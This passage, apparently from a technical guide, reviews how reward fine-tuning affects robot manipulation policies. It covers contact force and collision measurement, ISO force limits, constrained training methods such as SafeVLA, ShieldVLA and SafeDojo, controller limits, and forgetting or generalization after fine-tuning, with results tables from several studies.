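When a person corrects the policy, the team's method records the person's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. It then trains the policy towards the first and away from the second. The training towards the person's action is stronger where the critic's reward estimate is higher for that action than for the policy's current choice. A policy trained this way approached the bell from above.

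The comparison shows the gripper's path but not how hard it hit the bell. The policies also started out acting almost at random, with a few demonstrations to learn from, so no competent policy was being fine-tuned. But an engineer who logs only completion time and peak speed could miss the same fault in a fine-tuned policy.

### Hard contact after imitation alone

Reward training is not the only source of hard contact. In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from a policy trained on 800 successful demonstrations. In simulation, an arm with a thin probe had to follow the inner edge of a rubber and metal part and touch four regions. The team treated any force above 60 N as unsafe.

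They then fine-tuned the policy with PPO. The reward function gave positive reward for touching each region and for finishing, and penalized time, abrupt actions and force outside the safe range. Training also penalized departures from the initial policy.

| Measure | Initial policy | After reward fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 100% |
| Average duration | 48.5 s | 17.1 s |
| Median peak force | 105.4 N | 20.74 N |
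| Highest force | 8,452.5 N | 120.9 N |
| Force readings above 60 N | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Attempts with a reading above 60 N | 20% | 6% |

Some of these figures contradict each other. If the median attempt of the initial policy peaked at 105.4 N, at least half of its attempts exceeded 60 N, not 20%. Every force measure improved, so the policy almost certainly became gentler, but it is unclear by how much. The highest force, equal to the weight of about 860 kg, is also unrealistic, since a real arm would probably have stopped or broken before reaching it.

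An imitation policy can press this hard because it copies positions and has no direct information about force. If the arm and the surface together have a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, aiming 5 mm too deep produces 100 N. In these tests the part was up to 2 cm from its usual place, and the policy received only camera images and joint angles. Two other imitation policies also pressed too hard, with a diffusion policy peaking at 3,144.6 N and a VLA called π0.5 at 7,349.0 N.

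A fine-tuned policy that presses too hard may have inherited the fault from the initial policy. To find out, an engineer has to measure the initial policy's contact force in the same trials.

The fine-tuned policy was also much faster, so a policy can speed up without applying more force. Videos suggest that it sped up between contacts and slowed down near corners and contact points, much as Yuan and colleagues' policies slowed down to pour.

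It is less clear that the force penalty caused the improvement, because better aim would also reduce the force by making the probe run into the table less often. Pang and colleagues trained one policy with a reward for success alone, which also reached 100% success during training, but they report no forces for it. A run that left out only the force penalty would settle the question. All of their results come from simulation, so the forces on a real part could differ.

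### Limits for contact with people

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), limits how much force an industrial robot may apply to each part of a person's body. The limit is 140 N if the robot clamps a hand or finger, and 65 N if it clamps the face. For a brief impact from which the body part can move away, the specification allows twice as much force on most of the body, but not on the head. In 2025, ISO moved this material into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications, so that edition is the one to use for exact values.

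Mulkana and colleagues set a limit of 50 N, which is much stricter than the ISO limit of 140 N for a hand. Some of the runs that exceeded 50 N may therefore have stayed within the ISO limit.

ISO also limits pressure, which can be high even when the force is low. A force of 10 N on a screw tip of 1 square millimetre produces the same pressure as 1,000 N spread over a square centimetre. The handover trials included a small screw, so a force below 10 N does not prove that the contact was harmless. Mulkana and colleagues acknowledge that comfort also depends on the area and duration of contact.

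These limits protect people, not objects. A team that handles eggs or glasses has to set its own limits for them.

### What to log in an acceptance test

An acceptance test should run the initial and fine-tuned policies from the same starting positions and log, for each attempt:

- the time to completion, with failures listed separately, and how much of that time the arm stood still
- the length of the gripper's path
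- the peak speed of the gripper, and of the elbow or any other part that could hit someone
- the speed and direction of the gripper at each first contact
- the peak contact force, and how long the force stayed above the limit
- the area of contact, or at least the sharpest part that touched something
- the grip force
- any contact that the task did not require
- every time a safety system slowed or stopped the arm

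Jerk belongs in the same log, since it comes from the same position readings.

The force sensor has to take readings often enough to catch a short impact. In the earlier example of a 1 kg mass and a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, the impact lasts about 31 milliseconds. A sensor that takes 10 readings per second would miss about two-thirds of such impacts. Pang and colleagues took readings at that rate, one per control step, so they may have missed some peaks. Mulkana and colleagues took 250 readings per second on the real arm, which would give seven or eight readings during the same impact.

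A wrist force sensor does not measure how hard the gripper squeezes, because the forces from the two fingers cancel out. If the robot crushes the carrot it is supposed to put on a plate, the sensor may register little more than the carrot's weight. The squeeze has to be measured with fingertip sensors or estimated from the gripper's motor current.

Averages can hide rare but dangerous forces. The diffusion policy in the probe experiment had a median peak force of 6.76 N, far below its worst reading. The results should therefore include the highest force and the share of attempts above the limit.

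The test conditions also need to vary. In the handover trials, a cylinder and a small screw led to higher forces than a cube, so testing with only the cube would have understated the robot's contact force. The force also depended on where the object lay in the palm and on the person.

A small test in which no attempt exceeds the limit is weak evidence that a policy will stay within it. If none of 20 independent attempts exceeds the limit, the true rate of exceeding it could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 360 attempts, that figure falls to about 0.8%. The handover trials involved only 12 people, and attempts by the same person tend to be alike, so these trials are weaker evidence than 360 independent attempts would be.

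## Keeping force and collisions within limits

If an acceptance test shows that a policy presses too hard or hits things, engineers can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, train the policy to keep its average harm within a budget, or build a limit into the controller that drives the motors. The first two change what the policy learns, while the controller limit changes how the robot carries out the policy's commands, whatever the policy has learned.

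### From a fixed penalty to a budget

With a penalty, training maximizes the reward minus λ times a measure of harm, such as the number of collisions. The right λ is hard to guess. Suppose a careful policy succeeds in 80% of runs and collides in 2%, while a hasty one succeeds in 90% and collides in 10%. If a success earns a reward of 1, the hasty policy scores higher whenever λ is below 1.25. An engineer who sets λ to 1 therefore gets five times as many collisions as one who sets it to 1.5, and can't easily know this in advance.

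A budget lets the engineer state the acceptable amount of harm directly:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost and d is the budget. The usual method still subtracts a penalty, but it adjusts the price during training. The price λ is then called a Lagrange multiplier. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy and record the reward and cost of every attempt.
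2. Average the costs to get C, and replace λ with max(0, λ + α·(C − d)), where α is a step size.
3. Compute one advantage from the rewards and another from the costs, and combine them as A_R − λ·A_C.
4. Update the policy with PPO or GRPO, using the combined advantage.

Suppose the limit d is 0.05 collisions per run, the step size α is 2 and the multiplier λ starts at 1, so training favours the hasty policy. That policy averages 0.10 collisions per run, which raises λ by 0.1 per round. After three rounds λ is 1.3 and the careful policy scores higher. The careful policy averages 0.02 collisions per run, so the next round lowers λ to 1.24 and training favours the hasty policy again. Real policies change more gradually, but the multiplier and the policy can still oscillate.

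### What an average allows

An average budget of 0.01 collisions per run allows ten collisions in a thousand runs, whether the robot brushes a curtain or breaks someone's finger. To distinguish them, the constraint has to measure severity. An engineer could count every newton above a force limit, but an average budget of 0.5 N per run would still allow one run in a thousand to exceed the limit by 500 N. Squaring the excess makes that impact count as much as 2,500 impacts that are 10 N over. The estimated average then depends on a few rare runs, which makes the multiplier noisier.

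The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this kind of constrained training doesn't guarantee safety in any single run. Errors in estimating the cost can even push the average cost over the budget.

### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a budget to a VLA that controls a simulated household robot with an arm. The robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. The training scenes contained many hazards, such as tight corners, fragile items packed together and knives near a table's edge. Most violations counted as 1 against the budget for each time step they lasted, whatever their severity. The budget was 20% of the total that ordinary reward fine-tuning had settled at.

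Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per run:

| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| Reward only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Reward with penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Reward with budget | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

On the fetching task, reward fine-tuning alone tripled the safety cost, although the robot also succeeded far more often and so probably handled more objects. Across the three tasks, adding a limit on the cost reduced it by 84% compared with reward alone, without reducing success. In a separate test of several fixed penalties, none that kept the cost within the limit led to as high a success rate as the adaptive multiplier.

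The training environments mattered as well as the multiplier, because a policy can't learn to avoid a hazard that it rarely encounters in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained in single rooms without the added hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and the success rate fell to 64.5%.

The remaining violations were also spread over many runs. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, tested SafeVLA's fetching policy with small errors added to its movements. The policy succeeded in 55% of runs, but only 29% of all runs succeeded without a violation.

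### Learning which states are still recoverable

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that a multiplier penalizes risk everywhere. This can make a policy overly cautious where there is no danger, and it still doesn't show whether a particular state leads to a collision. Their alternative comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that identifies the states from which a robot can still stay safe.

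Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin, positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. Leaving out discounting, the safety value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

The value V of a state is the smallest safety margin that the best possible policy would reach from that state onwards. Suppose a gripper is 5 cm from a glass, moves towards it at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 6.25 cm to stop, so V is negative even before the gripper touches the glass. At 0.4 m/s it needs only 4 cm, so V is positive.

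ShieldVLA trains a critic to estimate the safety value of each observation and action. When the estimate is above a threshold, the policy learns from the task reward alone. Otherwise, training ignores the reward and pushes the action towards a higher safety value. The safety margins come from a vision-language model that rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. ShieldVLA calibrates those ratings with one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

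Tayal and Nambi report that, across five simulated environments, ShieldVLA reduced safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate, which counts only runs without a violation, by 0.13. The results for the individual environments are consistent with the gain in success but imply a smaller average reduction in safety cost, about 47%. The reductions range from 21% for household navigation to 74% for a Franka arm reaching past an obstacle.

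One experiment, on a small wheeled robot, separates the effect of the critic from that of the switch between reward and safety:

| Training | Success without violation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA's critic, used as a penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| ShieldVLA's critic, used as a switch | 54% | 6.9 |

Most of the reduction in cost came from a better safety signal, and nearly all the extra success came from removing the penalty where the robot was safe. The second result supports the complaint about timid policies. ShieldVLA doesn't strictly guarantee safety, because its critic is a learned estimate, and the trained policies still committed violations in every environment. The method has not yet been tested on a real robot.

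### Predicting collisions in a world model

Both methods let the robot collide during training, which is acceptable only in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the collisions into a world model. For each chunk of eight actions the policy proposes in that model, a small network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The method averages the 16 highest probabilities in each attempt and sets a limit of 0.2 on that average. The training data for each group of tasks included 750 simulated recordings with collisions and 750 without. Adapting the method to a real arm took only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

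These are the results on simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target object:

| Policy | Success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Initial policy with a run-time filter | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| Reward only (PPO) | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% |

About 83% of successes were collision-free under both SafeVLA and SafeDojo, so SafeDojo's advantage came from completing more tasks. The two methods tied at about 50% when obstacles were in positions that the policies had not trained on. On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 70% of trials, the best result of the methods compared, but the number of trials was modest.

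The method was meant to save engineers from choosing a penalty, but its results still depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value. On one task, success without collision was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The multiplier could adapt only a little during training, which used just 20 to 100 updates with a step size of 0.05.

*SafeDojo* acknowledges that its collision labels don't measure force. Its budget applies to contact predicted by the world model, whose errors the policy may exploit, so meeting the budget there doesn't show that the real robot meets it.

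### Trusting a safety score too much

A learned safety score has the same weakness as a learned reward. Suppose the camera images look the same whether the robot holds the carrot gently or crushes it, so the score gives both grips a cost of 0.05. No multiplier on that cost can make the policy prefer the gentle grip. If the hard grip drops the carrot less often, the reward favours it. The average predicted cost stays within the budget, so the multiplier falls towards zero and the training log looks good.

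A team could adapt the reward check that Luo and colleagues proposed by scoring executions with r − λ·c instead of r, for several values of λ, and seeing whether harmful executions outscore the ones they compete with. The team would have to identify harm from force-sensor readings or the simulator's records, not from the score being checked.

A team can also misunderstand why a safety score helps. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. They added a reward bonus for similarity to descriptions of good driving, and included similarity to sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" in the multiplier update. On the hardest driving setting, the share of runs with catastrophic costs (more than four times the budget) fell from 31.6% to 19.4%.

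Tests in a racing simulator gave no evidence that CLIP's danger score predicted crashes. The score was on average lower in the 1 to 40 steps before a contact than at other times. The multiplier update also averaged the score over thousands of steps, which removes any information about timing. Across 189 training runs, the danger score never changed the multiplier by more than 0.0004.

The improvement must therefore have come mainly from the reward bonus, perhaps because it made some cars less active. About 29% of the runs with CLIP had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5% without it. On the easiest setting, catastrophic runs rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, though each method had only three training runs. The researchers did not measure timing in the driving simulator itself, so there may still have been some anticipation there.

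Their earlier paper, *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), described the same kind of signal as anticipatory and illustrated this with a single run in which the danger score rose before the collision. One well-chosen example is weak evidence that a signal gives useful warning. A team that wants to rely on such a signal should measure how often it rises before harm and how often it rises when no harm follows.

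### What a controller limit guarantees

A controller limit applies to every command in every run. A position controller pushes harder the further the target is from the gripper, so capping that distance also caps the steady force. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a 2 cm cap limits the steady force to 10 N, even if the policy sets a target deep inside the table.

A force limit in the controller restricts only how hard the arm can steadily push. A moving arm can hit much harder than that, so the controller also needs a speed limit. Neither limit restricts how hard the fingers squeeze. A robot can also stay within every limit and still do the task wrong, for example by putting the wrong vegetable on the plate.

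Preventing collisions is harder because the controller has to know where the obstacles are. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning makes safety only a soft objective, and adds a layer that corrects a VLA's actions at run time. The layer uses a control barrier function, which typically limits the approach speed to a fixed multiple of the remaining distance. If the multiple is 2 per second, a gripper can approach an obstacle at up to 20 cm/s from 10 cm away, but only 2 cm/s from 1 cm away.

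If the camera places a glass 3 cm too far away, the gripper can still hit it. *Physical AI* notes more generally that such guarantees depend on an accurate model of the situation, which is hard to get for tasks with a lot of contact. The robot also has to touch some objects to do its job, so someone must specify which contacts to allow.

### When the limit stops the robot from working

The SafeDojo comparison used the run-time filter from *VLSA*. The filter raised the share of successes that were collision-free from 75% to 88%, but it lowered the success rate so much that the robot completed fewer tasks safely than without it. *VLSA* had reported that the filter increased success, so its effect on success probably depends on the policy it is applied to. *VLA-Stem* (2026) examined runs in which the filter avoided collisions but the robot still failed, and concluded that correcting each movement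 locally can interrupt the task.

Nguyen and colleagues describe one version of this problem, the "safe dead end", in which an action is harmless in itself but leaves the policy no safe way to finish. They tested a filter that chooses among the policy's likely actions by adding a bonus for predicted safety. On SafeVLA's fetching policy, the filter halved the safety cost but reduced success from 57% to 37%. Their own method intervenes mainly when the policy is about to repeat a move that has failed or caused a collision. It reduced the safety cost by only 13%, but success was still 56%.

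A policy trained with the force limit switched on can come to rely on it. If the controller caps the force, aiming 15 cm inside a box earns the same reward as aiming at its surface, so training doesn't correct the aim. The fault appears when someone moves the policy to a robot with a different controller. Subtracting a little reward each time the limit acts would discourage this, and would also make the policy less likely to get stuck against the limit.

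### Controllers that yield on contact

A controller can also give way instead of stopping. Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, trained a reflex controller that sits between a policy and the motors. They trained it in simulation against a virtual spring, a surface and a rail, with a penalty for force above a threshold. The controller has no force sensor and infers contact from the last half second of joint positions and commands.

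Two arms then had to lift a box with target hand positions up to 17.5 cm inside it. With an ordinary position controller, the simulated force grew as the targets got deeper, and at 17.5 cm the real arms shook violently and failed. With the reflex controller, the simulated force stayed at or below the 2 N threshold, and the real arms lifted the box every time. Whether a policy's commands are safe can therefore depend on the controller that executes them.

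The team also trained policies to insert a peg into a hole with 0.02 mm of clearance. These followed FORGE, an earlier method that gives the policy a maximum allowed force as input and penalizes any force above it during training. On the real arm, the reflex controller raised success from at most 22% to between 36% and 58%, depending on the error in the hole's estimated position. It also cut the average force by more than half.

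Peak force still reached 40 N with the learned reflex, four times the 10 N threshold, though it reached 74 N with the ordinary controller. A learned reflex makes hard contact rarer and gentler but doesn't prevent it. It also doesn't ensure progress, since nearly all the failures with either controller were pegs that entered the hole and then jammed. Each controller had its own insertion policy, so the results compare complete systems rather than the controllers alone.

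### Policies that are safe because they do little

A robot can learn to avoid collisions by standing still. In the racing simulator that Tetteh and Fleming used, none of 1,000 test runs completed even one of the track's seven stages. Across six training methods, average safety cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven (a correlation of 0.98), so the cars with the lowest cost had mostly driven less.

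A coarse safety signal can also reduce task success. When Tayal and Nambi replaced their graded margin with a yes-or-no signal for whether the robot was colliding, the Franka arm's safety cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate fell from 45% to 25%. They suggest that without a signal of how close a collision is, training switches to safety too early and keeps the policy away from places it needs to reach.

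A robot policy is sometimes right to give up on a task. On tasks that Zhang and colleagues had made practically impossible, the policy trained only on reward kept bumping into things and had an average cost of 71.7. SafeVLA explored for a while and then mostly stopped, with an average cost of 2.2. Stopping like this on a feasible task would be a fault.

A team can't distinguish the two by safety cost per run alone, so it also needs to report success and how far the robot got. A simple correction is to divide the average cost by the success rate, which gives the cost per completed task. The filter that halved the cost per run of SafeVLA's fetching policy reduced its cost per completed task by only 22%.

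## Testing the tasks that were not trained

A policy that has learned to put a carrot on a plate smoothly and gently may have become worse at everything else. People often call this a loss of generality, a phrase that covers four different problems. A policy can have one of them without the others.

If the robot could close a drawer before fine-tuning and now can't, it has forgotten an old task. If it picks up the carrot when asked for the cucumber, it is ignoring the instruction. If it fails when the lighting changes, it can't handle changed scenes. If it is no better than before at putting a spoon in a cup, it has gained nothing on new tasks, which is disappointing but not a loss of ability.

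| Problem | What to run | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Tasks the initial policy could do | Success before and after fine-tuning |
| Ignoring the instruction | Different instructions in the same scene | Which object the gripper approaches |
| Failing in changed scenes | The trained task with new positions, lighting or camera angles | Success in familiar scenes |
| No gain on new tasks | Tasks left out of the training | Success before and after fine-tuning |

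Researchers who train a policy on several tasks in a row usually measure forgetting as

average over j < T of ( S(j, j) − S(T, j) )

Here S(i, j) is the success rate on task j just after training on task i, and T is the last task. If the robot delivers the carrot 90% of the time right after learning to, and 85% of the time after learning four more tasks, the carrot task contributes 5 points. The measure leaves out held-out tasks, meaning tasks the policy was not trained on. It is also undefined when there is only one training task, so a team in that situation has to compare the fine-tuned policy with the initial one on held-out tasks.

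### What copying demonstrations does to other tasks

The loss of previously learned tasks is best documented for supervised fine-tuning. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from a VLA that had learned 117 simulated LIBERO tasks and trained it to copy demonstrations of one more. As training went on, success on the new task rose and success on 20 of the old ones fell. With too much training, the policy got worse even at the new task. It also did much worse on the new task when the team moved the objects, added others or changed the background.

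Their remedy, called RETAIN, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

With α at 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. On a real Franka arm that wiped a whiteboard or put plates in a rack, the usual methods succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in familiar scenes but 30% to 50% in changed ones. In the changed scenes, the averaged policies reached nearly 80% on the whiteboard and more than 60% on the plates. They also did about as well as the initial policy on 44 other real tasks. The team chose α on one changed scene and tested it on two others, so the result doesn't come from tuning α on the test scenes.

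In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger loss. Their simulated two-armed robot had an average success rate of 90.8% on ten tasks. After it was trained to copy demonstrations of two block-stacking tasks, it stacked blocks 93% of the time, but its average on the ten old tasks fell to 16.6%, with six of them at zero. With LoRA, the average on the old tasks was 28.0%, so LoRA alone gave little protection.

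Rehearsal worked better. Before fine-tuning, the team recorded the policy attempting each old task ten times, then mixed these recordings, including the failures, with the stacking demonstrations. The new policy kept 70.6% on the old tasks and reached 98% on stacking.

### How a policy stops using the instruction

Garg and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on a real two-armed robot. Before fine-tuning, the robot approached the right object in 70% of trials with unfamiliar objects but never grasped one. After 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube, it could grasp, but it approached the right object in only 40% of these trials.

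The likely reason is that every demonstration had the same instruction, so the policy could succeed from the image alone. The team then used 15 demonstrations with the red cube as the target and 15 with the green one, always with both cubes on the table, so that only the instruction determined which cube was right.

| Training data (30 demonstrations) | Right object, picking up | Right object, pick-and-place |
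|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 70% | 70% |
| Green cube only | 40% | 45% |
| Red or green, one cube on the table | 45% | 55% |
| Red or green, both cubes on the table | 50% | 75% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a gap of 5 or 10 points means little. But the three fine-tuned policies rank in the same order in both columns.

The last policy also never moved towards the right container in the pick-and-place trials, because all its demonstrations ended with the object in the air. The initial policy had done so in 25% of the trials. The success rate could not reveal this loss because it was zero for both policies. Garg and colleagues therefore record separately whether the robot approaches the right object, then moves to the right place, and finishes the task.

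The same reasoning applies to reward fine-tuning. If every attempt has the same instruction, even an accurate reward will score a policy that ignores the words as highly as one that uses them. A policy that always picks the carrot scores 100% when every instruction names the carrot, but only 50% when half of them name the cucumber. There is less direct evidence of this loss after reward fine-tuning, because all the measurements above were made after supervised training.

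### Learning five tasks in a row without forgetting

Reward fine-tuning can do far less damage to other tasks. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on simulated tasks one after another, without revisiting earlier ones. They used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, no KL penalty and rank-32 LoRA. Each LIBERO experiment had five training tasks and five held-out tasks. They ran every experiment three times.

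| Model and tasks | Trained tasks | Forgetting (points) | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO Spatial | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO Object | 55.6% → 93.2% | 1.0 | 19.6% → 25.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO Long | 83.0% → 89.8% | −2.4 | 83.3% → 86.6% |
| π0, RoboCasa | 18.9% → 29.5% | −0.1 | 18.8% → 21.5% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill | 51.6% → 70.9% | −1.0 | 40.0% → 51.0% |

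A negative number means success on earlier tasks rose while the policy learned later ones. Changing the order of the tasks made little difference, and the policy retained its skills after a sequence of 30 tasks.

Methods designed to prevent forgetting mostly hurt performance. On the Spatial tasks, averaging the weights after each task, as in RETAIN, limited the gain on trained tasks to 9.1 points, compared with 24.3 without it. Averaging also didn't reduce forgetting, which was 2.9 points. Replaying expert demonstrations preserved most of the gain but lowered held-out success by 2.3 points. Training on all five tasks at once raised success on those tasks by 28.9 points but left held-out success almost unchanged.

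The held-out tasks closely resemble the trained ones. All ten Spatial tasks ask the robot to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate, and they differ only in where the bowl starts. The 5.6-point gain therefore shows that practice from five starting places helped with five others, not that the robot learned anything about drawers or faucets. The RoboCasa tasks are more varied, but the trained ones still include turning a faucet on and the held-out ones include turning it off.

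### Testing the proposed reasons

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to a large pretrained model, LoRA, and reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts. They removed each in turn in experiments on the Spatial tasks.

| Version | Trained tasks | Forgetting (points) | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Supervised instead of reward training | 56.9% → 29.9% | 78.7 | 51.5% → 1.1% |
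| Small policy (12 million parameters) | 66.8% → 13.1% | 11.4 | 56.2% → 0% |
| Without LoRA | 56.9% → 7.3% | 40.9 | 51.5% → 0% |

The small policy's forgetting score looks mild only because success on each later task had already fallen, by an average of 63 points, before training reached that task, so there was little left to forget. The forgetting score alone therefore misses most of the damage.

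The argument for reinforcement learning is that it can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Supervised training can make a demonstrated action more likely even if the initial policy would never have taken it, so it can move the policy much further from where it started. The ablation supports this, since the supervised version learned each task well and then lost it. But the version without LoRA also used reinforcement learning and still collapsed, so reinforcement learning isn't enough by itself.

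The argument for size is that a large network has many directions in which its weights can change without affecting old tasks. To measure this, the team calculated

E = Σ f·g² / Σ g²

where g is the new task's gradient for each weight and f, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, measures how sensitive the old tasks are to that weight. Suppose the old tasks depend on one weight (f = 1) and not on another (f = 0). If the new task's gradient is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, E is about 0.01, so training would barely disturb the old tasks. The large model's E was 0.02 and the small one's was 0.16.

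This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. The small policy had learned from only 30 demonstrations, while the large one had been pretrained extensively. The team also scaled f by its largest value within each network, which makes its values hard to compare across networks.

For LoRA, the obvious explanation is that a low-rank update can change only a few things. The team's own measurements contradict it:

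| Update | Average effective rank | Variation across layers | Total size | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer changed. It was nearly the same for rank-512 LoRA and for training all weights, but only training all weights caused severe forgetting. Hu and colleagues suspect that variation across layers explains the difference, because without LoRA a few layers changed in very many directions and may have overwritten what they had stored.

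But the full update was also about ten times as large. The team kept the same learning rate when it removed LoRA, and a rate that suits a small addition may be far too high for 7 billion weights. The policy's low final success also suggests this. It averaged 7.3% over five tasks, so it can't have succeeded more than 36.5% of the time even on the task trained last. It was therefore failing to learn new tasks, not just forgetting old ones. Repeating the run with a lower learning rate would show whether LoRA itself protects the old tasks or only keeps the update small. Until then, LoRA is a sensible default for reward fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't prove that training all the weights must cause forgetting.

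The rank-32 LoRA addition is small, but it has enough capacity to learn the tasks from reward. Five tasks with 10,240 attempts each give 51,200 pass-or-fail results, which contain at most 51,200 bits of information, while the addition has about 100 million parameters. A demonstration contains far more information than a pass-or-fail result, which may be why LoRA sometimes limits supervised training.

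### Changed scenes

Reward fine-tuning helps a policy cope with some changes more than others. Liu and colleagues trained policies on 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, then tested them with changes to the scene's appearance, to the objects and instructions, or to the starting positions. Reward fine-tuning did about as well as supervised training when the appearance changed, better with new objects and instructions, and much better with new starting positions.

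Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern:

| Training | Familiar scenes | New positions | New objects or wording | New appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% |
| PPO, 1 million steps | 75% | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% |
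| PPO started from the supervised policy, 1 million steps | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% |
| PPO with a KL penalty, 1 million steps | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% |

The large gain on new positions makes sense because the arm often misses during trial and error, and the policy learns what to do next. Liu and colleagues saw their reward-trained policy recover when a grasp failed or when someone moved the object partway through, while the supervised policy continued without adjusting. The demonstrations came from a motion planner and probably never showed such mistakes.

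Part of PPO's original lead came from comparing it with a weak supervised policy. Poyarkov and colleagues trained their supervised policy on 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early, and it outperformed the published one, which was trained on 16,000. PPO's lead over this stronger policy averaged about 15 points across all the changed scenes, instead of 20.

The KL penalty in the last row pulled the policy towards the supervised one for the first 100,000 steps, then fell gradually to zero by step 300,000. It halved the training needed without making the policy less robust. Starting PPO directly from the supervised policy was worse, because that policy's weakness on new positions largely remained. The team ran most versions only twice, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

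### From one training task to 144

The policies that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on reward did well in altered surroundings but showed no clear gain on new manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld ML45 benchmark. They conclude that reward fine-tuning mainly refines how a robot carries out its actions and does little for tasks it hasn't trained on.

Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, asked whether more training tasks would change this. Their simulated robot, controlled by π0.5, had to pick up household objects. The training sets ranged from one object in one scene to 12 objects in 12 scenes each, or 144 tasks. The initial policy succeeded about 30% of the time on each set. The team compared three methods:

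- copying the policy's own successful attempts
- freezing the policy, drawing 32 candidate action chunks and running the one that a trained critic rates highest
- training the policy itself towards actions that the critic rates highly

Training on one task lowered success on unseen objects and helped little, if at all, in unseen scenes. With training on more tasks, the two methods that use a critic began to improve success in both cases. The largest gains over the initial policy were 58 points in unseen scenes and 39 points on unseen objects. Copying successes did much worse on unseen objects.

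The kind of variety in the training set mattered as well as the amount. When the team trained on one object in up to 16 scenes, the policy succeeded more often in new scenes but did hardly better than the initial policy on new objects. Training on eight objects, in one scene each, improved success with both new scenes and new objects. New objects often need a different grasp, while new scenes mostly just look different. Success with forks and knives, for example, improved once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grasp.

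A policy can still forget how to do some tasks while its average improves. With 144 training tasks, the policy trained towards the critic's ratings improved its average on unseen objects, but it picked up unseen wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the initial policy. The frozen policy with 32 candidates picked up the same bottles about 44% of the time.

Success can also drop without the network forgetting anything. After training on one or four objects, the critic chose badly among that frozen policy's actions on unseen objects, so the policy did worse than the initial one even though its weights hadn't changed. Switching the critic off would restore the old behaviour.

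On LIBERO, training on up to 64 tasks gave no gain on the unseen tasks, which often involve different objects, motions and goals. Copying successes caused substantial forgetting, while selection by the critic caused very little. Korniak and colleagues didn't test their strongest method on LIBERO.

### When training on one task narrows a policy

Hu and colleagues found almost no forgetting, whereas Korniak and colleagues found it after a single training task. The two results are compatible because the studies tested and trained their policies differently. Hu and colleagues tested close relatives of the trained tasks, used LoRA and learned only from fresh attempts. Korniak and colleagues tested objects that needed other grasps, collected only 200 attempts per task and reused old data. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

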